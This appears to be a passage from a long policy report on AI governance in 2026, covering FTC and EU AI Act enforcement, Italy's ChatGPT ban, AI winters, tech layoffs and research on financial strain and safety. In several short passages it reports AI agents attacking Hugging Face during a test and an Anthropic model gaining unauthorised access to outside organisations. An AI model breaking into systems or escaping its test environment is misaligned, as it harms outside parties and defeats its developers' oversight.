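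The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can do more to a company that misleads it. On 30 September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and can sue those that deceive the public. If a company advertised a safety framework and then ignored it, the commission could treat this as deception. As under SB 53, a vague promise would be hard to enforce. Even an inquiry that only gathers documents may make managers more careful about what they claim.

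The FTC also enforces some of the competition law that makes companies wary of agreeing to slow down together. Sacks wrote in September that technology leaders who want a slower pace should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", but that is true only of a company acting alone. Clear FTC advice about which safety agreements are legal would remove one of the companies' reasons for not attempting a joint slowdown.

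Congress designed the commission to be independent of the president. But Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now sits on Clayton's task force. A company under investigation may reasonably conclude that its relations with the White House matter as much as the evidence.

### The November outages

The United States had a major technology failure on every weekday from 12 to 17 November 2026. Microsoft's email services went down. A fault then stopped flights from taking off nationwide for four and a half hours, the longest such halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Other failures hit United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the network of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Even some of Trump's allies wanted a better explanation.

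Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that the outages were separate failures linked to maintenance and technical changes, and that no state had coordinated them. According to The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026), officials traced the halt in air travel to a router technicians had installed in Arkansas.

AI may still have contributed. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that an unnamed person in the technology industry blamed AI programs for changing software faster than older systems could handle, as Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports. Two unnamed people told the news site Nextgov/FCW that most of the outages were linked to hurried repairs of security flaws with AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). If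 they are right, AI companies imposed a cost on airlines and banks that did not appear in the AI companies' own accounts. But the evidence is anonymous or second-hand, and an ordinary router fault explains the most disruptive failure.

The administration made no demands of AI companies over the outages. Trump said "It's fine". The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* reports that he assembled expert teams to help the aviation agency and asked Congress for money to modernise its systems. Mullin suggested that companies warn customers before large software updates, but added, "We're not pressuring the industry to do it." Chuck Schumer wanted a team of intelligence officers to challenge the official explanation and report by 1 December.

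An administration that doubts AI caused the failures has no reason to punish AI companies for them, so its restraint is weak evidence of how it would treat a disaster with a clear cause. It did mobilise quickly when planes stopped flying during the outages. On 22 November Clayton said that updates to AI models and computing systems would bring further disruptions (Parks, 2026, *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*).

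On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows it. In November he announced that the SEC would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes the order as part of an attempt to improve the technology's reputation. It adds that a binding rule would need a formal process and could violate companies' freedom of speech. If the SEC goes ahead, listed companies would have to use the term, but they would still not be required to audit their AI.

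### Have the signatories kept their promises?

The task force met all six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

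The statement names no company that has already hired its auditor or set up its board committee. Some may have done so quietly, and Anthropic and OpenAI were already working with outside evaluators, but a deadline four weeks away suggests that most signatories still had something to arrange. The dates do improve on the accord, because anyone can check on 1 January whether Meta has an auditor. It will take longer to find out whether the auditor sees enough to be useful.

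If the companies meet these dates, they will have auditors about three months after signing and a year before the Illinois audit requirement begins. Much stricter rules will back the Illinois audits, but a year is a long time in AI, and the White House could bring all six companies into one room and ask for dates.

### How far presidential pressure can be trusted

Supporters of executive action can point to this speed and to powers that no state government has. A president can demand secret information under defence laws, deny a company military contracts and negotiate with China. When an AI system causes a serious accident, he can respond within hours, while legislators may need months to agree on a bill. He can also apply pressure before he knows exactly which rule he wants, which helps when the technology changes faster than anyone can write rules.

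In 2026 Trump wanted American companies to stay ahead of China, the military to face no limits set by a supplier, and voters to think better of AI. The accord served his aim with voters and did little to weaken American companies against China. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons conflicted with his aim for the military, and Anthropic is the company he punished. Lindblom would also expect a president to treat AI companies leniently if he wants their investment to continue. Trump could still turn against the companies if AI became a serious political danger to him.

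Biden's order had a different weakness, which was that it could not survive a change of president, although it dealt directly with biological weapons and with models that copy themselves, and its author seems to have meant it seriously. Trump's accord is even easier to abandon because nobody has to revoke it. Trump could stop asking about the auditors, or a company could let its auditor's contract expire. AI companies plan data centres and models years ahead, so they can wait for a president to lose interest or for the next one to take office in January 2029.

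These powers outlast any one president's use of them. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a later defense secretary might try to apply it to a supplier whose agents keep breaking into other systems, since the court looks at what a company does with its product, not at its motives. A future president who cared about loss of control could also use the Defense Production Act to restore the reports Biden required within months.

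The new Congress could make the accord harder to abandon without passing a law. Its committees could question the signatories' executives under oath about whether their companies have hired an auditor, what the auditor was allowed to see and what it found. Lying in that testimony would be a crime, whereas a company that breaks the accord risks only Trump's displeasure.

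## The European Union's AI Act and Italy's ChatGPT ban

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, ten days after the software fault that prompted the order. The European Union took more than five years to propose its AI Act, pass it and gain the power to fine frontier AI companies under it. But Italy's order was about privacy and children, while part of the Act deals directly with long-term risks such as loss of control and biological weapons.

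### Italy's order

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' credit cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. On 30 March the Garante's president issued an emergency order limiting OpenAI's use of personal data from people in Italy.

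Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list the grounds for Italy's order against ChatGPT. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for training on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. GPT-4 had come out 16 days before the order, but none of the grounds concerned what a more capable model might do.

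OpenAI could not run ChatGPT for Italians without processing their data, so it blocked access from Italy. Sam Altman said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records the conditions and how OpenAI responded. The main ones were these:

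| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain how it trains models on personal data | Published a notice and linked to it from the sign-up page |
| Let people object to the use of their data | Added online forms, including an opt-out from training |
| Correct false statements about people, or delete the data | Took deletion requests and said it was still researching correction |
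| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
| Exclude minors by their stated age, and plan proper age checks | Asked for a date of birth, admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who said a parent had agreed, and later chose an outside firm to check ages |
| Run a publicity campaign agreed with the Garante | Placed an interview and notices in newspapers without the Garante's agreement |

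ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after it left. The Garante almost certainly caused most of OpenAI's changes, since OpenAI's reply followed the list of conditions point by point and arrived two days before the deadline. OpenAI applied the changes across Europe, and ANSA (2023) quotes the Garante as saying that some of the new information also reached users elsewhere. But a child could get past the age check by typing a false birthday, and none of the changes addressed long-term risks.

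OpenAI had little money at stake in Italy. According to Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024), the company later complained that a €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period under investigation. That implies revenue of less than €1 million. OpenAI was probably more worried that other countries would copy Italy. By late April, Europe's privacy authorities had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

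### Why the fine failed

The Garante imposed that fine in November 2024 and ordered OpenAI to pay for a six-month publicity campaign. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled both. The court found that the Garante no longer had the authority to punish OpenAI, so it did not decide whether the company had broken privacy law.

Under the GDPR, a company with its main European office in one EU country deals mainly with that country's privacy authority. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. OpenAI registered an Irish subsidiary four days after the bug, and in February 2024 Ireland's authority formally recognised the subsidiary as the company's European base. The Garante had opened formal proceedings three weeks earlier. It argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before Ireland took over, but the court held that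 it should have sent the unfinished case to Ireland's authority, as other European authorities had already done with theirs.

ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to take up the open questions. That may take a long time. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* cites a claim by the privacy group noyb that Ireland has collected only 0.6 percent of its fines on large technology companies, with many of the fines under appeal. The annulled decision was the only final GDPR penalty in Europe over generative AI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

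Losing access to Italy led OpenAI to change its conduct within a month, while three years of investigation and litigation resulted in no fine. National authorities can still issue urgent temporary orders under the GDPR, even against a company based in Ireland.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in April 2021 mainly covered particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and those rules took effect in August 2025. Every provider has to document its models, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

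The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", those whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or safety. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries this risk, and the Commission can designate others, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. *Article 55* requires providers to test these models adversarially, reduce the systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using them, report serious incidents, and protect the models from hackers.

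The AI Act's safety requirements are very general, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A company that signs the code has to write a safety framework and decide in advance how much risk it will accept. It also has to send the Commission a report on each new model, normally by the time of release, and in most cases use outside evaluators.

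As in California, the company sets its own limits. But SB 53 mainly requires a company to follow the framework it has written, whereas the Act requires it to reduce the risk. The Commission could therefore argue that a company did too little even if it followed its framework.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the copyright rules. Meta signed none of it, arguing that the code went further than the Act. Meta still has the same legal duties, but under *Article 53* of the Act, a company outside the code must show the European Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

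### The maximum fine for Meta

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or up to €15 million if that revenue is below €500 million.

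Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion. That is about 6,000 times California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Meta's capital spending that year was about $72 billion, so the fine would equal about one month of that spending.

Whether a $6 billion fine would deter a company depends on how likely the company thinks it is. Suppose releasing a model early would earn an extra $1 billion, and the company expects a one-in-ten chance of the full fine. The expected fine is $600 million, so the company still gains by releasing early. The fine would outweigh the gain only if the company put the chance above one in six, and after Italy's experience, few companies would guess that high. An order to withdraw a model from Europe might worry them more, since they would start losing customers at once.

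### The Omnibus delay

The Act's largest set of rules covers "high-risk" uses, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to December 2027. The Omnibus also postponed the rules for AI built into products that already need safety approval, from August 2027 to August 2028.

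Much of the pressure for a delay came from European companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making it harder for Europe to compete. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had also called for a pause. In September Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank whose 2024 report on competitiveness was influential in Brussels, said the high-risk stage should wait until its drawbacks were better understood. He also claimed that the GDPR had raised data costs for European firms by about 20 percent compared with American ones.

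The Commission proposed the delay that November, arguing partly that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. Civil society groups objected that people whom an algorithm wrongly rejected for a job or loan would go unprotected for longer.

Much of this fits Lindblom's argument, since officials who feared losing investment postponed a law they had already passed. But the companies had also asked for a pause in the rules on general-purpose models, and they did not get it. The Commission's online text of the Act marks each passage that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Article 53, which contains the basic duties for these models. The duties for models with systemic risk also stayed in force, and the Commission's powers began on schedule. The delay therefore did little to weaken the part of the Act that concerns long-term risks, though it showed companies that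 a deadline in the Act can move if enough of them complain.

The rules on frontier models may have survived partly because they fall mainly on American companies. A European bank or carmaker that uses AI has much more to fear from the high-risk rules.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. It questioned more than 30 companies because they had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Other requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor models after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

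The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face attack and about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in October that the companies had received the requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

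On 6 November the office sent both companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. This was the latest enforcement step publicly known by early December. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, a stricter reporting duty would not be enough, because a company cannot report an attack it has not noticed.

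The code of practice still covers more near misses than California's law does. Signatories have to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of it, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that the code didn't require it to report the Hugging Face attack.

It may have a better argument that the Act did not apply at all. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that although the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and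 affects the EU market.

The Commission can point out that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development. The companies can reply that this refers only to models they later sell. A court may have to settle the dispute, which matters greatly because a very capable model could first escape human control while its developer is still testing it. On the official's reading, the Commission could act after such an escape but could not enforce precautions beforehand.

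### Has the Act changed what companies do?

The AI Act's most likely direct effect seems to be the publication of training data summaries, because companies had commercial and legal reasons to keep this information secret. Yet more than 30 companies had not published one a year after the duty began. California has required similar summaries since January 2026, so companies that did publish may have been responding to either law. The summaries list data sources, which reveal little about whether a model is dangerous.

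The treatment of manipulation is more relevant to safety. Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, two months after the code named it as one of its four risks. Google presented the change as a result of its research, and may well have planned it before signing the code. In April 2025, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, but it then signed the code, which requires it to assess manipulation. If OpenAI's reports to the Commission contain serious tests for manipulation, the Act is probably the reason, but the reports are confidential.

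The Act may also have influenced Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises in mid-September to embed evaluators. The AI Office had asked about outside evaluation less than three weeks earlier. But the Hugging Face attack is a more obvious cause, and giving evaluators employee-like access goes beyond what the code requires. The code did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause training, which it did in February 2026, about half a year after signing.

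None of this shows that a company delayed a frontier model or made one safer because of the Act. But by December 2026 the Commission had been able to punish violations for only four months, so the lack of an example is weak evidence that the Act will fail. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Virkkunen as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She could apply that demanding principle by blocking a release, which the Commission had not publicly done.

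### A world standard or a separate market

Anu Bradford argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that EU rules often become global rules without any treaty. Companies want to sell to Europe's large and wealthy population, and it is often cheaper to make one product that meets the strictest rules than to make several. The argument fits frontier models fairly well, because the result of testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon applies in every country, and any safeguard trained into the model can protect Americans too. As a small example, OpenAI responded to Italy by changing its privacy forms for the whole of Europe.

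Bradford's argument is weaker when a company can easily treat Europe separately. Training a second model is expensive, but OpenAI needed only a day or so to block Italy. Companies have also held products back from the EU. Google released its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, about four months after its American and British launch, once it had answered questions from Ireland's privacy authority. In 2024 Meta withheld models that could handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. Both decisions came before the Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect and had more to do with privacy than with the Act, so they don't show that the Act has made companies withhold products.

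Companies could also stay in Europe and comply mainly on paper. They write their own frameworks, choose how much risk is acceptable and send in reports that the public cannot read. The AI Office can catch a careless report only if its staff understand the model well enough to notice what is missing. The office has appointed a scientific adviser to help with testing. A panel of outside experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also supports it. It has opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be its best source on incidents that never reach the press.

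If the Commission became much stricter, a company could keep its most capable model out of Europe and use it in California to help build the next one. European customers would have to use an older model. The Commission would have little authority over the withheld model unless it escaped and attacked something in Europe.

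## Earlier slumps in AI and technology

AI research lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Technology companies also had lean years after 2000 and, more briefly, in 2022 and 2023. Their cuts in those years are a useful guide to what an AI company might cut in a slump, though few of them were building anything their own staff thought could escape human control.

### The AI winters

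An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research falls sharply. Researchers began using the term in 1984, when AI was fashionable and some who remembered the 1970s expected another collapse. They predicted that pessimism would spread from researchers to the press and then to funders.

The first slump was in machine translation. In 1966 a committee of seven scientists gave the US government a very sceptical report on the field and called for more basic research on language. The government then sharply cut funding for machine translation.

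Britain cut AI funding more broadly. In 1972 the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an expert on the mathematics of fluids who had never worked in AI, to review the field. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill says he agreed to describe how it "appears to a lay person" after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

He saw value in automating particular tasks and in modelling the brain, but thought little of the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect the two. One of his objections was the "combinatorial explosion". With ten options at each step, a program that tries every sequence of moves has to check a million sequences to solve a six-step puzzle and a trillion to solve a twelve-step one. Methods that worked in small demonstrations therefore failed on real problems.

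The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) printed Lighthill's survey of AI with comments from four other scientists, including Donald Michie, who had built up AI research at Edinburgh. The government still ended its support for AI at most British universities. Large-scale support returned only in 1983, when Japan's plans for a new generation of computers prompted the Alvey Programme, worth about £350 million over five years across several fields of computing.

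In the United States, most of the money for AI research came from the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA. In 1963 it gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million for a computing project that included AI, and it kept giving about $3 million a year, with few conditions, until the 1970s. In 1969 Congress told the department to fund only research with a direct military purpose. DARPA also spent about $3 million a year on developing programs to understand speech, but ended that work in the mid-1970s, when the programs could still handle only a small vocabulary and rigid grammar.

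By the 1980s companies were selling AI as a product. Many customers bought Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the programming language that AI researchers preferred. Manufacturers had sold perhaps 7,000 of them by 1988, but the market had already collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations could do the same work for much less money. Histories of the field often value the lost market at about half a billion dollars. The manufacturer Lisp Machines, Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and DARPA cut its AI spending around the same time.

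The field was easy to stop because only a few people had to change their minds about funding it. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* describes the council that hired Lighthill as the main funder of British university science, so researchers it turned down had few other places to apply. American laboratories depended almost as heavily on DARPA and had little income from customers. The makers of Lisp machines did have customers, but many were laboratories and defence contractors spending government money. Frontier AI companies now have investors in several countries and millions of paying users, so one sceptical report could not close them.

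None of these funders was worried that AI was dangerous. Lighthill complained that it could do too little. The statistician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided people could keep it under control. Hardly anyone used the winters to work on how to control such a machine, so people were no better prepared for powerful AI afterward. The winters may have delayed it, though computers were then far too slow for today's methods anyway.

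### The dot-com bust

Between March 2000 and October 2002 the Nasdaq index, made up largely of technology shares, lost 78 percent of its value. Telecommunications companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was doubling every few months, when it was doubling about once a year. According to the trade association USTelecom, capital spending by American network companies fell from about $118 billion in 2000 to about $57 billion in 2003.

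The cable stayed in the ground, and estimates at the time suggested carriers were using less than 5 percent of it. Global Crossing, which had built a network linking several continents, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 and listed $22 billion of assets. A Singaporean company later bought about 60 percent of it for $250 million, which valued the whole business at roughly $400 million. Owners who had paid so little could charge much less for capacity, which helped online video and cloud computing grow. By 2005 Google was looking for unused fibre to buy.

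An AI slump could leave data centres behind in the same way. A buyer who got one cheaply out of bankruptcy could train models for less than the original owner, and might be less careful. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, while fibre lasts for decades. After a long slump, the buildings and their power connections would be worth more than the computers inside them.

The bust also removed many competitors. Amazon had raised about $670 million by selling bonds a month before the market peaked, which helped it pay its bills while rivals closed. Its shares still fell by more than 90 percent, and in January 2001 it cut 1,300 jobs, about 15 percent of its staff. It now has roughly 40 percent of American online retail sales. Google, still a private company during the bust, handles about 90 percent of the world's internet searches. More start-ups survived than people tend to remember.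 The economists Brent Goldfarb, David Kirsch and David Miller estimated in 2007 that nearly half of dot-com start-ups were still operating in 2004.

If a slump left only two or three frontier AI companies, each would have less reason to fear losing customers by waiting, and they could agree on limits more easily. But companies survive a slump by having cash at the right moment. Amazon's bond sale is no evidence that it ran its warehouses carefully, and an AI company with the weakest safeguards in the industry could survive in the same way.

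At least one large company became more careful during the bust. In January 2002, after computer worms had spread through Microsoft's software, Bill Gates told his staff to choose security over new features. Microsoft then took about 8,500 engineers off their normal work on Windows for nearly two months to look for flaws, which it estimated cost more than $100 million. Microsoft could afford this because it was still very profitable, and it was under pressure from customers who had already been hurt by attacks. An AI company that was short of cash and facing a disaster that had not yet happened would find it much harder to do the same.

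### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

In 2022, interest rates rose and advertisers cut their budgets. Technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to lay off staff, including some whose job was to look for harm.

Meta began cutting back early. In September 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who examined new products for possible harms. Meta said most of the work would continue elsewhere in the company. Two months later it laid off 11,000 people, 13 percent of its staff. These cuts went beyond ethics specialists. According to VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter's AI and ML layoffs matter*, they included an entire 50-person research team that worked on subjects such as chip design and making machine learning more efficient.

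Twitter made much deeper cuts. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 for $44 billion, in a deal that left the company owing about $13 billion. Mother Jones' *All the Twitter Teams Elon Musk Has Cut (So Far)*, citing Bloomberg, reported that he planned to remove about 3,700 of 7,000 employees. He dismissed the whole team that worked on the ethics of Twitter's algorithms. Gizmodo noted that the team's head, Rumman Chowdhury, had launched a contest that rewarded outsiders for finding bias in the algorithms.

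Twitter's safety cuts are unusually well documented because Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used its legal powers to demand the numbers. Its *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) compares the day before the takeover with the end of May 2023. The number of trust and safety engineers fell by 80 percent, from 279 to 55, and the total number of trust and safety staff, including contractors, fell by 30 percent, from 4,062 to 2,849. These figures come from the company, which eSafety found had not fully complied with its demand.

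Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that Twitter had gone from just under 8,000 employees to about 1,500, which is also a cut of about 80 percent. He therefore cut the safety engineers at about the same rate as the rest of the staff. The wider safety workforce shrank less because Twitter kept 88 percent of its contracted moderators, who did most of the moderation.

The median time Twitter took to respond to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 to 12 hours for public posts and from 16 to 28 hours for private messages. Twitter relied on reports to find hateful private messages because it had no automated tools for detecting them. Financial strain is only part of the explanation, because Musk also wanted looser rules. Twitter reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, apparently in Australia alone, and gave them no extra scrutiny.

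Microsoft cut its ethics and society team even though it had no shortage of money. The team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products, had about 30 members in 2020. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that a reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven, with most of the others moving to different teams. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team in March 2023.

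Microsoft saved very little by dismissing the team's last seven members, who were among 10,000 employees being laid off. Losing them may have mattered more for particular products. While testing Bing Image Creator, the team had found that the tool could closely imitate living artists, so the team proposed blocking the artists' names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the product without blocking them. Microsoft said it had made other changes to address the concern. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes its rules on AI, and said its total investment in responsible AI was growing.

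| Company | Ethics or safety staff | Whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen disbanded | 13% of staff laid off in November 2022 |
| Twitter | Safety engineers down 80%; all trust and safety staff, including contractors, down 30% | Employees down about 80% |
| Microsoft | Ethics and society team cut from about 30 to none, mostly by transfer | Roughly 5% laid off, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* |

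These teams mostly dealt with bias, harassment and copying. None had the job of checking whether a model could escape its developers' control, so their treatment is only indirect evidence about long-term risks.

The present AI boom began in the same months. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three weeks after Meta's layoffs. Microsoft announced its own layoffs in January and a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI five days later. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose about eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, even though private investment in AI as a whole fell slightly. The downturn therefore did not slow frontier AI. Microsoft cut its ethics team while rushing to take advantage of the boom, which suggests that safety staff can lose their jobs in good times too.

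### Financial strain, injuries and plane crashes

A handful of layoffs cannot show whether financial strain generally makes companies less safe. Workplace injuries are a better test because they are common and thousands of companies report them. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched injury records from 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009.

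When a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, a typical amount of variation in the data, injuries in its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the next year. The average workplace had about four injuries a year per 100 employees, so this means roughly two more per 1,000. The increase was larger than earlier estimates of how much injuries change after a safety inspection that ends in a fine. Injuries did not predict later debt, so the cost of accidents probably did not push these companies into borrowing.

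A badly run company might still have both high debt and many accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed how much cash some companies had for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 a temporary tax cut let companies with foreign profits bring the money home cheaply. Injuries fell at their workplaces, compared with similar workplaces whose owners had no such profits.
- When lending froze in 2007 and 2008, companies that happened to have large debts falling due were short of cash. Their injuries rose.
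- When oil prices went up, oil companies had more to spend on their other businesses. Injuries fell in those businesses.

When scaled to the same change in cash flow, the effects were 8.7, 11.9 and 8.4 percent. The scaling is rough, since the first two events changed cash flow by less than a third of that amount. Each test also has a flaw. For example, the companies with debts falling due already had a different trend in injuries, and the oil comparison uses only 19 companies. But the flaws differ, so they are unlikely to explain why all three tests gave similar results.

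Lenders can add to the pressure, because loan agreements often let them intervene if the borrower breaks a condition, such as a limit on total debt. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety worsens after lenders gain this control, and attributes the change to their demands for lower costs. An AI company that borrows to build data centres could face the same demands from lenders who have no reason to care about harm that would occur after their loan is repaid.

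Airlines are a closer comparison in one respect, because a crash can kill many people who do not work for the company. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the operating margins of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) with their accidents the following year, adjusting for factors such as flight length and bad weather in Alaska. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident record of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

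That estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with its own record in other years, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safe flights. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect. She suggests that the largest may find it easier to raise money, or that government inspectors may leave them less freedom to cut back on safety.

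Like the large airlines, Google and Meta can pay for safety work out of other profits. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside investors, so a slump would probably strain them more. No AI company has inspectors like those who check airlines, but the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 might eventually make safety spending harder to cut.

Cohn and Wardlaw's explanation for their results applies at least as strongly to AI. Spending on safety pays off slowly, and its benefits are hard to show to investors because serious accidents are rare. A company does bear part of the cost of an injury, through lost work, insurance and the higher wages that people want for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw very tentatively estimate this cost at about $99,000 per injury, yet companies short of cash still let injuries rise. An AI company would bear a much smaller share of the cost of a catastrophe,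 so it has less reason to be careful.

Nobody can estimate how much a 10 percent fall in an AI company's revenue would raise the risk of losing control of a model, because there aren't thousands of past cases to base an estimate on.

### The case for a slowdown

A slump, like a shortage of data centres, could slow rival companies at the same time. Researchers and legislators would then have longer to prepare, and each company would lose fewer customers by waiting. If a slump delayed a dangerous capability from 2027 to 2029, the Illinois auditors would have been at work for a year when it arrived.

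Mining provides some evidence for this view. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) followed American metal mines over three decades in which the world prices of 16 metals rose and fell. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1 percent, its injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15 percent and its violations of safety rules by 0.13 percent. A 20 percent rise in price would mean about 3 percent more injuries per full-time worker, even though the mine would be earning more.

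The explanation is that safety takes time as well as money. Miners can't dig while they are training, and the mine loses more revenue from that when metal prices are high. To separate the effect of having more cash from the effect of this time pressure, Charles and colleagues looked at mines whose owner also had mines producing a different metal. When the price of the other metal rose, the owner had more cash but no new reason to hurry work at the first mine, and injuries there fell.

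This fits what happened at Microsoft, which had plenty of cash and was in a great hurry. It also means the effect of an AI slump should depend on its cause. If customers lost interest in new models, a company would have less money for safety but also less reason to rush. If investors withdrew while customers still wanted the next model, the company would have less money for safety and just as much reason to release early.

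A delay also helps only if people use it to work out how to control very capable machines. Hardly anyone was working on this in the 1970s, so the delay then achieved little. Many more people work on it now, but a large number of them work for the companies that would be cutting costs. If their own budgets survived the slump, universities and government institutes could hire some of the researchers who lost their jobs, but these researchers would lose access to the companies' unreleased models.

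## The 2008 financial crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act

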